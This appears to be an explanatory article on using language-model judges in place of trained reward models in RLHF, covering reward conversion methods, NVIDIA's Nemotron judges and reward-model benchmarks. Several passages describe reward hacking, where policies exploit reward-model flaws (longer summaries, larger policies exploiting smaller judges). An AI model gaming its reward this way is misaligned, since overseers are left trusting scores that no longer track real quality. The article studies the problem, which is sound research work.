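# Language-model judges in place of trained reward models, and RLHF without an offline preference phase

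## What does a reward model do, and what is the "offline phase"?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to write responses that people prefer. People compare two or more responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than people can supply, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would pick. The reward model scores responses from the main model, called the policy, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its scores.

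Because human preference data is expensive, many developers have tried using an existing language model, called a judge, to read a response and write an assessment of it. *Efficient Online RFT with Plug-and-Play LLM Judges* (Agnihotri and Pandey, 2025) proposes completely replacing the usual reward model with a small judge, and says that this removes the "offline phase" of RLHF. Whether it can do so depends on what the reward model contributes and on which of two different steps "offline" refers to.

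### The classic pipeline

Much of the later work follows a method from OpenAI. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to train models that summarize Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to many kinds of instructions and introduced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

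The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors write good responses to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and developers train an existing language model to imitate those responses. This gives a reasonably competent policy, and developers keep a frozen copy of it for later use.

Next, models write several responses to each prompt, and labelers rank them by preference. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses at a time, on about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of four yields six comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36. The labels are noisy. Labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so even a perfect model of the average labeler would often disagree with any single one.

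Reward fitting then turns the stored comparisons into a scalar reward model. Developers take a language model, add a small output layer that returns one number, and train it to give the higher number to the response that people preferred. The reward model can be much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of up to 175 billion parameters, partly to save computing power and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

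Online reinforcement learning starts only after this. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response, called a rollout. The reward model scores the rollout, and the algorithm uses the score to make similar responses more or less probable. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts at this stage, none of them with human labels. Nobody had rated the rollouts either, since the policy had only just written them, so the reward model scored them in place of a human rater.

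The score is only part of the reward. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

reward = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π_start(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the rollout and r(x, y) is its score. The two π terms are the probabilities that the current policy and the frozen copy assign to the rollout, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A rollout that has become much more probable than it was at the start loses part of its score. Averaged over many rollouts, the log term equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty discourages the policy from producing only one kind of answer and keeps rollouts fairly close to the texts the reward model was trained on.

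Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons of the improved policy's outputs and fitting a new reward model to those comparisons. But most of the comparisons for InstructGPT came from the supervised policies, so its reward model was trained on relatively few outputs from late in a policy's training.

### From comparisons to scores

Labelers supply choices, but reinforcement learning needs numbers. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two. It assigns each response a hidden strength r and assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their strengths:

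P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If a reward model scores response A at 2.0 and response B at 0.5, the gap is 1.5. Sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people would choose A about 82% of the time.

Reward fitting adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is:

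loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the labeler chose A, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the labeler chose B, the loss is about 1.70, and training pushes them in the opposite direction about four and a half times as hard.

Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability and the same loss, because adding a constant to every score changes neither, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A score of 2.0 therefore has meaning only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt.

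### What PPO and GRPO do with the scores

Both OpenAI projects used proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO compares each rollout's reward with the reward expected from the policy, and the difference is the rollout's "advantage". A positive advantage makes the words of the rollout more probable, and a negative one makes them less so. PPO limits each update by no longer pushing a word's probability once it has moved far enough in the desired direction. A value function, usually another large language model that is also being trained, estimates the expected reward. Lambert therefore counts four models in a PPO run: the policy, its frozen copy, the reward model and the value function.

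Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does without the value function. The policy writes a group of rollouts for one prompt, and the algorithm measures each score against the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four rollouts score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the mean score is 1.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.61, so the advantages are roughly 1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. Adding ten points to every score would not change the advantages.

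This matters because many judges compare responses more naturally than they score them. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in a close relative of GRPO, the advantage is an average of score differences between pairs of rollouts. A model that only compares two responses can supply those differences.

Under either algorithm, the policy can't learn from a rollout until it has a score. A batch of 128 prompts with eight rollouts each needs 1,024 scores, and a training run goes through many batches. A scalar reward model produces each score in one pass through the network, while a judge has to generate text first, sometimes including long reasoning.

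### Reward hacking

A reward model only approximates human preference, and training a policy against it exploits the places where the approximation is poor. Stiennon and colleagues found that their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, the largest they used to train policies, often missed improvements that made a summary shorter. They asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the model scored the edited versions higher. When the edit shortened the summary, the model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Training against such a model can therefore push a policy toward longer summaries.

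To test the effect of heavier training, the same team trained a range of policies against an early reward model, with penalties of different strengths. Labelers then compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, their quality fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

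Reward hacking means that the policy's score from the reward model rises while its real quality stalls or falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a proxy reward "unhackable" if raising it can never lower the true reward. They showed that, across all possible policies that choose with some randomness, this holds only if the proxy or the true reward is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training.

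The practical question is therefore how far a policy can train before quality starts to fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats this decline as a special case of reward hacking. Its experiments replaced human annotators with a fixed "gold" reward model, which made true quality easy to measure. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes the result, the gold score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and then declined.

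*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a stricter threshold, counting a policy as reward hacking only if it ends up with a lower true reward than the policy it started from. A policy that gains ten points of real quality and then loses four while its score keeps climbing has hacked its reward in the broader sense, but not in this one. Two papers can therefore report different amounts of hacking from similar training curves.

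### Two meanings of "offline phase"

Training is "online" when it uses responses that the current policy has just generated, and "offline" when it uses stored data. Reward fitting is offline. In offline preference tuning, developers train the policy itself on stored preference pairs, most often with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

| | Reward fitting | Offline preference tuning |
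|---|---|---|
| Model in training | The reward model | The policy |
| Data | Stored preference pairs | Stored preference pairs |
| Product | A scorer for use in reinforcement learning | A policy that already leans towards the preferred responses |
| Effect of dropping it | Rollouts need another source of scores, such as a judge | Reinforcement learning starts from a policy without this tuning, usually the supervised one |

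Reward fitting and offline preference tuning can use the same data, which is probably why they are easy to confuse, but a pipeline can include either step without the other. InstructGPT used reward fitting but no offline preference tuning. A developer who uses DPO alone does offline preference tuning but has no reward model for a judge to replace. Using a judge can remove the need for reward fitting, but whether the policy benefits from a round of DPO before online training is a separate question.

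Agnihotri and Pandey conflate the two. Their abstract says reward-model training often requires "an offline preference-tuning phase", which would normally suggest DPO, but they replace the reward model. "Offline" was also used loosely before that. Stiennon and colleagues used "offline setting" to mean sending labelers large batches of comparisons and then retraining on everything collected so far, which falls under reward fitting in the table.

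### Prompted judges and trained judges

"Judge" covers two kinds of model. A general judge is an ordinary language model that is prompted to judge but not trained for the task. A trained generative reward model also writes its verdict as text, but it was first trained on preference or scoring data. Lambert's textbook calls both generative reward modeling, "a.k.a. LLM-as-a-judge", and the wider literature often groups them too. Either kind becomes a reward model once its verdicts are used to train a policy, and either is vulnerable to reward hacking.

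Training a judge can closely resemble fitting a reward model. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) trains a generative reward model to read two responses and output "A" or "B" for the better one. The model learns first from unlabeled response pairs, then from human preference data. The paper shows that the loss for this second stage is the Bradley–Terry loss plus a term that discourages overconfidence. The model outputs a letter instead of a number, but it still uses the same underlying statistical model and needs labeled pairs. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes supervised training on judgments as the most common way to train a judge, and also covers DPO and reinforcement learning that rewards a judge for reasoning its way to the correct verdict.

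Much of the evidence for "generative" rewards concerns these trained models, so it is of little help in judging whether a developer can skip reward fitting. Evidence about general judges is more relevant. Xu and colleagues, for instance, study strong judges with no additional training, alongside a conventional reward model. Agnihotri and Pandey's own judge is closer to the trained kind. It is a frozen model of 7 billion parameters with a written scoring guide and a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of added weights. The adapter affects only 0.8% of the parameters, but developers still have to train it on examples.

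Their proposal rests on three independent claims. The first is that a judge is accurate enough to replace a trained reward model, which needs support from actual policy training as well as from tests on stored preference pairs. The second is that reward-model training is the cost bottleneck of RLHF. That depends on the total cost, including the cost of running the scorer on every rollout, where a judge may be more expensive. The third is that the offline phase can be dropped, which could be true of reward fitting but not of offline preference tuning, or vice versa.

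## How does a written judgement become a training reward?

PPO and GRPO need a numerical reward for every rollout, but a judge writes text. Developers can convert the text to a number in several ways. The method they choose affects how well the reward separates a good rollout from a slightly better one, and how many times the judge has to run.

### Scoring one response at a time

The most direct method is to prompt the judge to end with a score, on a line such as "Score: 7", and have a short program extract the number. If the program can't find a readable score, it has to run the judge again or assign a default.

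Whole-number scores are coarse. If all eight rollouts for a prompt score 7, the group mean is also 7, so every GRPO advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Ties are fairly common. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that their judge gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of test pairs.

The expected score is finer. Before a language model writes a word or number, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Suppose a judge is about to write its score and puts a probability of 0.1 on 5, 0.6 on 7 and 0.3 on 8. The most likely score is 7, but the expected score weights each possible score x by its probability p(x):

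expected score = sum of x · p(x) = 5 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.3 = 7.1

For another response, the judge might assign a probability of 0.3 to a score of 5, 0.6 to 7 and 0.1 to 8. The most likely score is again 7, but the expected score is 6.5. Using expected scores therefore breaks the tie between the two responses without extra computation by the judge.

This helps less with a reasoning judge, because its reasoning has usually determined the score before it gives one, and nearly all the probability is on one number. Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the reasoning, which could have gone differently. To capture that, developers can run the judge several times and average the scores. When Song and colleagues averaged two scores per response, ties fell to 2.3%, and with eight scores they fell to 0.47%. Average accuracy on four tests of reward models rose from 77.2% with one score to 79.6%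 with two and 81.4% with eight, though eight scores require eight times as much judging.

A rubric replaces the single score with a list of smaller ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to train a model that answers questions about images. Several large models draft the criteria for each question in advance. Each criterion has a weight and is labelled "essential" or "additional". If a program can check a criterion, such as whether the response gives the time shown on a clock, the judge only extracts the value from the response, and the program compares it with the correct one. The judge doesn't see the correct value, because it might copy that value instead of reading the response. For criteria that need interpretation, the judge awards 0, 0.5 or 1.

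The reward is the weighted sum of these credits, with one important exception. It drops to zero if the response fails any essential criterion, or if it only partly meets two or more of them. Suppose a question asks for the total on a receipt. Stating the right total is essential and has a weight of 0.6, explaining the calculation has a weight of 0.3, and answering briefly has a weight of 0.1. A brief response with the right total and half an explanation earns 0.6 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.85. The same response with the wrong total would earn 0.25 from the sum alone, but the exception reduces it to zero, so the policy can't make up for a wrong answer with good presentation. (The full method also stretches the credits within each group of rollouts, so that nearly equal ones still differ.)

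Across three training sets, models trained with rubric rewards scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher, averaged over 15 benchmarks, than models rewarded for a correct final answer. The rubric pipeline uses no human preference pairs, but its judge still needed training. Yu and colleagues had several frontier models score sample responses against the rubrics, then trained the judge to reproduce the median score.

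### The probability of a verdict

Many judges compare two responses and finish with "A" or "B". Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, gave an early account of how to turn this verdict into a reward. The judge compares the rollout with a reference response to the same prompt, such as a human-written one. If p is the probability that the judge assigns to the rollout's letter, then:

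reward = log[ p / (1 − p) ]

Taking the log-odds of the judge's preference probability reverses the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts score gaps into preference probabilities. A probability of 0.82 gives a reward of about 1.5. A judge can therefore supply rewards to ordinary PPO without the extra output layer of a scalar reward model.

Mahan and colleagues also tested how much training such a judge needs, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The first test used held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preference labels come from an AI model. When the untrained judge had to pick a letter immediately, it was right 52.25% of the time, barely better than chance. When it reasoned in writing first, the majority vote of 32 attempts was right 67.75% of the time. A scalar reward model and a judge trained just to output the correct letter both reached 73–74%.

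To train a judge that reasons, the team sampled several reasoned verdicts for each pair, then used DPO to make reasoning that led to correct verdicts more likely than reasoning that led to wrong ones. This is still reward fitting, because DPO here trains the judge, not the policy. The trained judge was right 73.9% of the time on UltraFeedback. When the team trained the judge only to imitate its own correct reasoning, it was right 67.4% of the time, no better than without training.

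The gains from reasoning were larger on unfamiliar data. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the DPO-trained judge scored 81.9%, against 78.9% for the judge trained to output only a letter. In a second experiment, the training pairs covered mathematics, code and logic. The scalar model scored about 94% on held-out pairs of the same kind, slightly above the reasoning judge's 90.2%. But on RewardBench's reasoning questions, the scalar model scored below chance, while the reasoning judge scored 87.2% and an untrained judge 76.6%.

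Reasoning also makes the probability a poor reward. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a judge has written several paragraphs in favor of response A, it is almost certain to write "A". The probability ends up near 0 or 1, whether one response is slightly better or far better. *GRAM* avoids this by leaving out the reasoning, but this makes the judge less accurate. Even without reasoning, the probability measures the judge's confidence, and a judge can be very confident about a small difference.

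### Counting wins

The method in *RRC* ignores the probabilities and counts verdicts. In its first version, the judge compares the rollouts for a prompt with each other, and each rollout's reward is proportional to its number of wins. A rollout that beats five of its seven competitors gets 2.5 times the reward of one that beats two. Because the all-or-nothing verdicts add up to a graded total, the judge can reason at length without the reward losing its gradations.

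Counting wins is complicated when a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because no ranking is consistent with all three preferences. Wang and colleagues run each comparison several times and record how often each side wins. A program then accepts the most lopsided results first and overrides any weaker result that would complete a cycle.

The second version compares each rollout with a set of "anchor" responses and counts how many the rollout beats. A fixed reference model writes the anchors, so the standard of comparison doesn't shift as the policy changes.

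Wang and colleagues tested the methods by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. They fitted a scalar reward model and a judge of the same size on the same 40,500 human preference examples, but only the judge learned from the labelers' written explanations. The results below are for policies that reason before answering. AlpacaEval 2 is a chat test graded by a language model, and MATH-500 is a set of math problems with known answers.

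| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 27.4% | 38.8% |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2% | 42.0% |
| Judge, probability of the verdict | 35.8% | 41.2% |
| Judge, wins within the group | 38.7% | 46.4% |
| Judge, wins against anchors | 39.4% | 47.8% |
| Judge, wins against anchors, eight votes per comparison | 41.3% | 48.6% |

The AlpacaEval results alone could mean that the policy had learned to write answers that language-model judges score highly. The MATH-500 results make that less likely to be the whole explanation, since those answers are right or wrong. The method of converting verdicts into rewards also made a large difference. On mathematics, the same judge was slightly worse than the scalar model when the reward was the verdict's probability, but more than four points better when the reward was based on counting wins.

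### Why pairwise judging is expensive

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of rollouts. Eight rollouts make 28 pairs, and 16 make 120. A plain-language summary of *IRPM* gives the example of 100 candidate answers, which need nearly 5,000 comparisons. Many judges also favor either the first or the second response they see, and running every comparison in both orders to cancel out this bias doubles the total.

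A training step with 128 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt has 2,048 rollouts to score. A pointwise judge can score them in 2,048 calls, while comparing every pair of rollouts for the same prompt takes 15,360.

| Method | Judge calls for 16 rollouts |
|---|---|
| One stated or expected score each | 16 |
| One rubric each | 16 |
| Average of eight stated scores each | 128 |
| Verdict against one reference response | 16 |
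| Every pair, one order | 120 |
| Every pair, both orders | 240 |
| Wins against four anchors | 64 |
| Wins against eight anchors | 128 |

Ranking rollouts against anchors takes fewer judge calls than comparing every pair only when there are fewer than half as many anchors as rollouts. *RRC* presents anchors as a way to reduce the computation needed for ranking, but it got good results with eight or 16 anchors, and neither number saves calls for a group of 16 rollouts. For a group of 64, eight anchors would need 512 calls, while the full set of pairs would need 2,016.

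Other shortcuts use fewer comparisons per rollout. Song and colleagues describe one earlier method that runs a knockout tournament and another that picks a single rollout as the reference for the rest. They note that nobody had measured how much quality such approximations lose. Their own method makes no comparisons during policy training.

### Training a pointwise judge from pairwise data

A pointwise judge, which scores responses one at a time, takes little compute to run but is hard to train. This is because human preference data usually records which of two responses is better, and collecting reliable scores for individual responses costs more. *IRPM* trains a pointwise judge using only preference pairs.

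Song and colleagues started with HelpSteer3, a public set of more than 40,000 response pairs with human preference labels. They removed very long pairs and pairs where the labelers saw little or no difference, and kept about 21,000. For each remaining pair, the judge writes four critiques of the preferred response and four of the rejected one, each ending in a score. It reads each response without seeing the other.

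The training algorithm, however, compares the two groups of scores. A score for the preferred response gets a reward of +1 if it is above the rejected response's average score, and a score for the rejected response gets +1 if it is below the preferred response's average. All other scores get −1.

Suppose the judge gives the preferred response scores of 8, 7, 6 and 4, averaging 6.25, and the rejected response scores of 7, 5, 5 and 3, averaging 5. Each score is compared with the other response's average. The preferred response's 8, 7 and 6 are above 5, so they earn +1, while its 4 earns −1. The rejected response's 7 is above 6.25, so it earns −1, while its other three scores earn +1. GRPO then makes the critiques behind the two scores that earned −1 less likely. If labelers called the preferred response "much better", a score must be on the correct side of the other response's average by more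 than one point to earn +1. The judge isn't told which response was preferred, so it can earn these rewards reliably only by generally giving better responses higher scores.

Song and colleagues had derived a more exact reward than +1 or −1 from the Bradley–Terry model. It averages the sigmoid of the gap between each preferred score and each rejected score. Training collapsed with this reward, which kept rising as the gap widened, even after the order was correct. GRPO's normalization amplified the effect until the scores ran to the extremes of the scale. The simpler +1 or −1 depends only on whether the order is correct, so it removed the incentive to keep widening the gap.

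To compare methods fairly, the team trained several reward models from one 32-billion-parameter model and the same 21,000 pairs. On two accuracy tests, the pointwise judge averaged 77.1%, nearly matching a pairwise judge at 77.7%, while a scalar reward model averaged 71.6%. Reasoning accounted for part of the result, since a smaller judge lost 2.4 points when it wrote only a score, without a critique.

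The judge's scores also worked as a training reward, improving a 7-billion-parameter policy from 47.9% to 54.0% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The policy improved less with a well-known scalar reward model or with RRM, a pairwise judge that needed 32 comparisons for every eight rollouts. Averaging four of the judge's scores per rollout took as many calls as RRM and raised the result to 56.6%, higher than with a second pairwise judge. The other reward models were trained on different data, so these results are weaker evidence for the method than the accuracy comparison.

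*IRPM* makes a judge cheaper to use, but it doesn't remove reward fitting, since the judge still learns from stored human preferences.

### How NVIDIA trained the judge for Nemotron 3

NVIDIA has published the designs of three language models, Nemotron 3 Nano, Super and Ultra, along with the judges it used to train them. These releases show how the steps fit together in a large pipeline.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a policy with about 30 billion parameters, trained with the help of a judge with 235 billion. For each word, the policy uses only about 3 billion of its parameters and the judge about 22 billion. The judge is about seven times larger by either count. NVIDIA chose a generative judge because earlier research had found that such judges generalize better than scalar reward models, which should reduce reward hacking.

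The judge started as Qwen3-235B, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. NVIDIA trained it on HelpSteer3, part of a collection of about 140,000 votes from a public website where people compare chatbots, and synthetic safety examples. Every pair of responses appears in both orders so that the judge doesn't learn to favor one position.

For each pair, the judge reads the conversation and both responses, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and writes three numbers. Two are helpfulness scores from 1 to 5, one for each response. The third is a ranking from 1 to 6. In the model card for a later version, NVIDIA's *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026), 1 means that response 1 is much better, 3 that it is slightly better, 4 that response 2 is slightly better, and 6 that response 2 is much better.

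NVIDIA trained the judge with GRPO, sampling eight judgments for each pair. The reward for a judgment depends on how far its numbers are from the correct labels:

R = −10 · (format error) − |error in score 1| − |error in score 2| − |error in ranking|

The format error is 1 if the judgement breaks the required format and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect judgement receives a reward of 0, and any other judgement receives a negative reward.

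NVIDIA's model card uses a simple example in which the user asks for 1 + 2, response 1 is "1+2=4" and response 2 is "1+2=3". Suppose the correct labels are helpfulness scores of 1 and 5 and a ranking of 6. One judgment gives scores of 2 and 5 and a ranking of 5:

R = −10 · 0 − |2 − 1| − |5 − 5| − |5 − 6| = −2

Another judgment misses the arithmetic error and gives scores of 4 and 4 and a ranking of 3. It earns −3 − 1 − 3 = −7. GRPO makes the reasoning behind the first judgment more likely and the reasoning behind the second less likely, without anyone having to label the reasoning itself.

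This is reward fitting on a very large scale. Nemotron is therefore evidence that a trained generative reward model can replace a scalar one in a major pipeline, but not that developers can skip reward fitting.

### From 120 comparisons to 16

Nano's policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and NVIDIA arranges them in a circle. The judge compares each response with the next, and response 16 with response 1. This takes 16 calls, whereas comparing every pair would take 120. Each response appears once in first position and once in second, which helps to cancel any position bias. A response's base reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores.

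The shortcut relies on the judge giving each response its own score. If the judge only named a winner, each response would have zero, one or two wins, and its reward would depend heavily on which neighbors it was compared with. A helpfulness score of 4 has some meaning outside the pair, although the neighbors may still influence it.

The ranking comes into play only when both responses in a pair have the same helpfulness score. NVIDIA then adjusts the scores as follows:

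new score 1 = score 1 + (3.5 − ranking)

new score 2 = score 2 + (ranking − 3.5)

If both responses score 4 and the ranking is 3, the new scores are 4.5 and 3.5. No whole-number ranking equals 3.5, so the adjustment always breaks the tie. It can also leave tied responses further apart than responses that originally had different scores. If both responses score 4 and the ranking is 2, the new scores are 5.5 and 2.5, three points apart, while a pair that originally scored 4 and 3 stays one point apart.

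### Controlling length

When NVIDIA trained Nano with these rewards alone, its responses quickly grew longer, mostly in the reasoning before the answer. NVIDIA doesn't consider this reward hacking, because the judge sees only the answer and the policy was reasoning more to get better scores. But most chat prompts don't need long reasoning, and the extra text makes the model slower and more expensive to use.

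NVIDIA's solution compares the lengths of the 16 responses to the same prompt. For the reasoning part, each response gets a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = 1 − (length − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length)

The program subtracts the group's average weight from each response's weight, multiplies the difference by 0.5 and adds the result to the base reward. It then does the same for the answer part. If four responses have reasoning of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 5,000 words, their weights are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The average is 0.5, so the adjustments are +0.25, +0.125, −0.125 and −0.25. Responses to a difficult prompt that needs long reasoning aren't at a disadvantage, because each is compared only with others to the same prompt.

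These adjustments are small compared with the five-point helpfulness scale, so a clearly better long answer still wins. The response with the shortest reasoning can also receive a bonus of 0.5, and the one with the shortest answer can receive another. A response receives a bonus only if its base reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile, which stops the policy from earning it with short, poor answers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy.

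A judge's reward is usually altered before it reaches the policy. Nano's final reward combines two averaged scores, an occasional tiebreak, two length adjustments and two possible bonuses, and NVIDIA had to choose the size of each.

### Why Ultra needed a larger judge

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter policy and a new judge, again built from Qwen3-235B. NVIDIA added more recent human preference data and used the judge in more of the training. Nano's policy learned from its judge in a separate stage, between two rounds of training on tasks that programs can check. Super's policy learned from its judge throughout the main round of reinforcement learning, alongside tasks such as mathematics and coding, and again in a final stage devoted to human preferences.

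Ultra, which NVIDIA released in June 2026, has 550 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the Qwen judge NVIDIA had used before. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when that model was smaller or less capable than the policy. Judges that reason were harder to exploit, but "substantial failure cases" remained. NVIDIA therefore built the new judge from the supervised fine-tuned version of Ultra and trained it on more data.

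If this pattern holds generally, it is a problem for proposals that rely on a small judge. A 7-billion-parameter judge might be good enough for a small policy but fail with a stronger one, even if its accuracy on stored pairs stays the same. But the evidence is limited, because the report describes the exploitation without measuring it, and NVIDIA increased the judge's size and training data together, so it is unclear how much size alone contributed.

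Ultra's judge and policy share an origin but are separate models, whereas in DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2 the policy judges itself. The judge's influence on the finished Ultra model is also partly indirect. NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist "teacher" models, including one for chat that learned from the judge's rewards. Ultra then generated its own responses and learned to match the teachers' probabilities for each successive word.

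### Redirecting a judge with written principles

If a scalar reward model rewards the wrong thing, developers normally have to collect new preference pairs and retrain it. A language-model judge can follow written instructions, so in principle they can change its criteria by editing the prompt.

NVIDIA trained its later judges to apply principles reliably. An early 32-billion-parameter version (NVIDIA, 2025) scores a single response by how well it follows a principle the user supplies. The judges for Super and Ultra apply principles to pairs of responses. NVIDIA used these principles to guide Super's behavior on topics such as safety and its own identity.

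In an example from the model card for Ultra's judge (NVIDIA, 2026), a user asks about the weather in Los Angeles. Response 1 explains that it has no access to real-time data, and response 2 gives the city's typical temperatures. The accompanying principle is that the response should state that it has no access to real-time data. Response 1 clearly does better on that principle, though many people might find response 2 more helpful. If developers supply no principle, the judge judges by general helpfulness instead.

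When there are several principles, the judge writes two helpfulness scores and a ranking for each principle, followed by an overall judgment. Only the overall scores become rewards. The judge therefore decides how to balance the principles, whereas the rubric method of Yu and colleagues uses fixed weights.

NVIDIA trained Ultra's chat teacher in several rounds. After each round, its developers tested the policy on internal chat benchmarks to find weaknesses and prepared data to address them. They could then give the same judge principles aimed at those weaknesses for the next round. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, this made targeted improvements possible "without retraining the reward model itself". The judge still needed initial training on preference data to learn how to apply a principle.

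## Do judges match trained reward models on accuracy tests?

Judges that reason in writing are better than scalar reward models at telling right answers from wrong ones in code and usually in mathematics. The best scalar models are better on everyday chat and safety, and one with only 8 billion parameters leads three of the four best-known tests. General judges come closer when they score each response several times, but only trained models have reached the top scores on chat and safety.

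### How the tests work

An accuracy test is a set of prompts with two or more stored responses each, one of them labeled as best. The score is the share of prompts on which the reward model ranks that response first. The tests take little compute because they don't require training a policy.

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first comprehensive test of this kind. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, so guessing scores 50%. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that many pairs come from two earlier chatbot tests, with labels that people checked by hand. Other pairs are deliberately misleading, contrast a working program with a buggy one, or test whether a model correctly identifies requests that should be refused.

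The best models now score above 95% on RewardBench, which is close to its ceiling. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two responses in a pair usually come from different models, so a judge can often pick the better one from its formatting. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 reward models and found that an increase in RewardBench score from about 80% to over 90% didn't reliably come with better results on seven newer tests. The 96.2% that Agnihotri and Pandey report for their small judge is a RewardBench score, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on harder cases.

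According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), RM-Bench measures whether reward models can detect subtle changes in content without being biased by style. In its "easy" pairs, the better response has the more elaborate style. In "normal" pairs the styles match, and in "hard" pairs the worse response has the more elaborate style. Random guessing would score 50% on all three types, but a model that always chose the more elaborate response would get every easy pair right and every hard pair wrong.

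*JudgeBench* (2024) pairs correct and incorrect answers to difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. It was very hard for early general judges. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the correct answer 50.9% of the time when it chose directly, and 56.6% when it first wrote its own answer.

A model that scores the two answers separately has a 50% chance of guessing right. A pairwise judge has to pick the correct answer when the answers are shown in both orders, so guessing independently each time would score only about 25%. RewardAnything, an 8-billion-parameter judge, was right 77.1% of the time when the correct answer came first and 65.1% when it came second, but only 62.6% in both orders.

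RewardBench 2, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, introduced, has one correct response and three incorrect ones for most prompts. This lowers the chance score to 25%. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished messages from real chatbot users, so reward models are less likely to have seen them in training. The test has six categories:

- **Factuality:** avoiding false statements.
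- **Precise instruction following:** obeying exact rules, such as answering without the letter "u".
- **Mathematics:** reaching the correct answer to questions from school to college level.
- **Safety:** refusing or complying with a request as appropriate.
- **Focus:** answering the actual question. The incorrect responses answer a slightly altered version of it.
- **Ties:** handling questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. This category has its own scoring method.

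The best scores in the comparison by Liu and colleagues show how much room each test has left.

| Test | Responses per prompt | Score from guessing | Best score | Type of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2 | 50% | 97.8% | Scalar |
| RM-Bench | 2 | 50% | 96.0% | Scalar |
| JudgeBench | 2 | 50%, or about 25% if both orders must be right | 86.2% | General |
| RewardBench 2 | 4 for most prompts | 25% for most prompts | 86.5% | Scalar |

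These scores are from 2025. General models have improved greatly since then, so today's best general judges would probably do better.

### The strongest scalar reward models

All three scalar records in the table belong to one family of models, Skywork-Reward-V2. The Chinese company Skywork AI released the eight models, which range from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in July 2025. Liu and colleagues trained them with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and attribute the results to better data.

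The team began with a small set of preference pairs that people checked using search engines, code and language models. They trained a reward model, found the pairs it got wrong, and looked for similar pairs in a large public pool. Language models labeled these new pairs, guided by human-labeled examples. After eight rounds, the team applied automatic checks to the rest of the pool and kept 26 million of the original 40 million pairs.

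The 8-billion-parameter Llama version averaged 85.8% across seven tests. An experimental version reached 88.6% by also learning from discarded pairs with their labels reversed. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, general models from 2024, averaged 70.4% and 70.8%, about the same as the smallest Skywork model.

Human judgment was crucial to this result. In a test of the first round, filtering the new data with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Skywork-Reward-V2 is strong evidence for scalar reward models, but it shows how much they depend on the human labels that developers hope to avoid.

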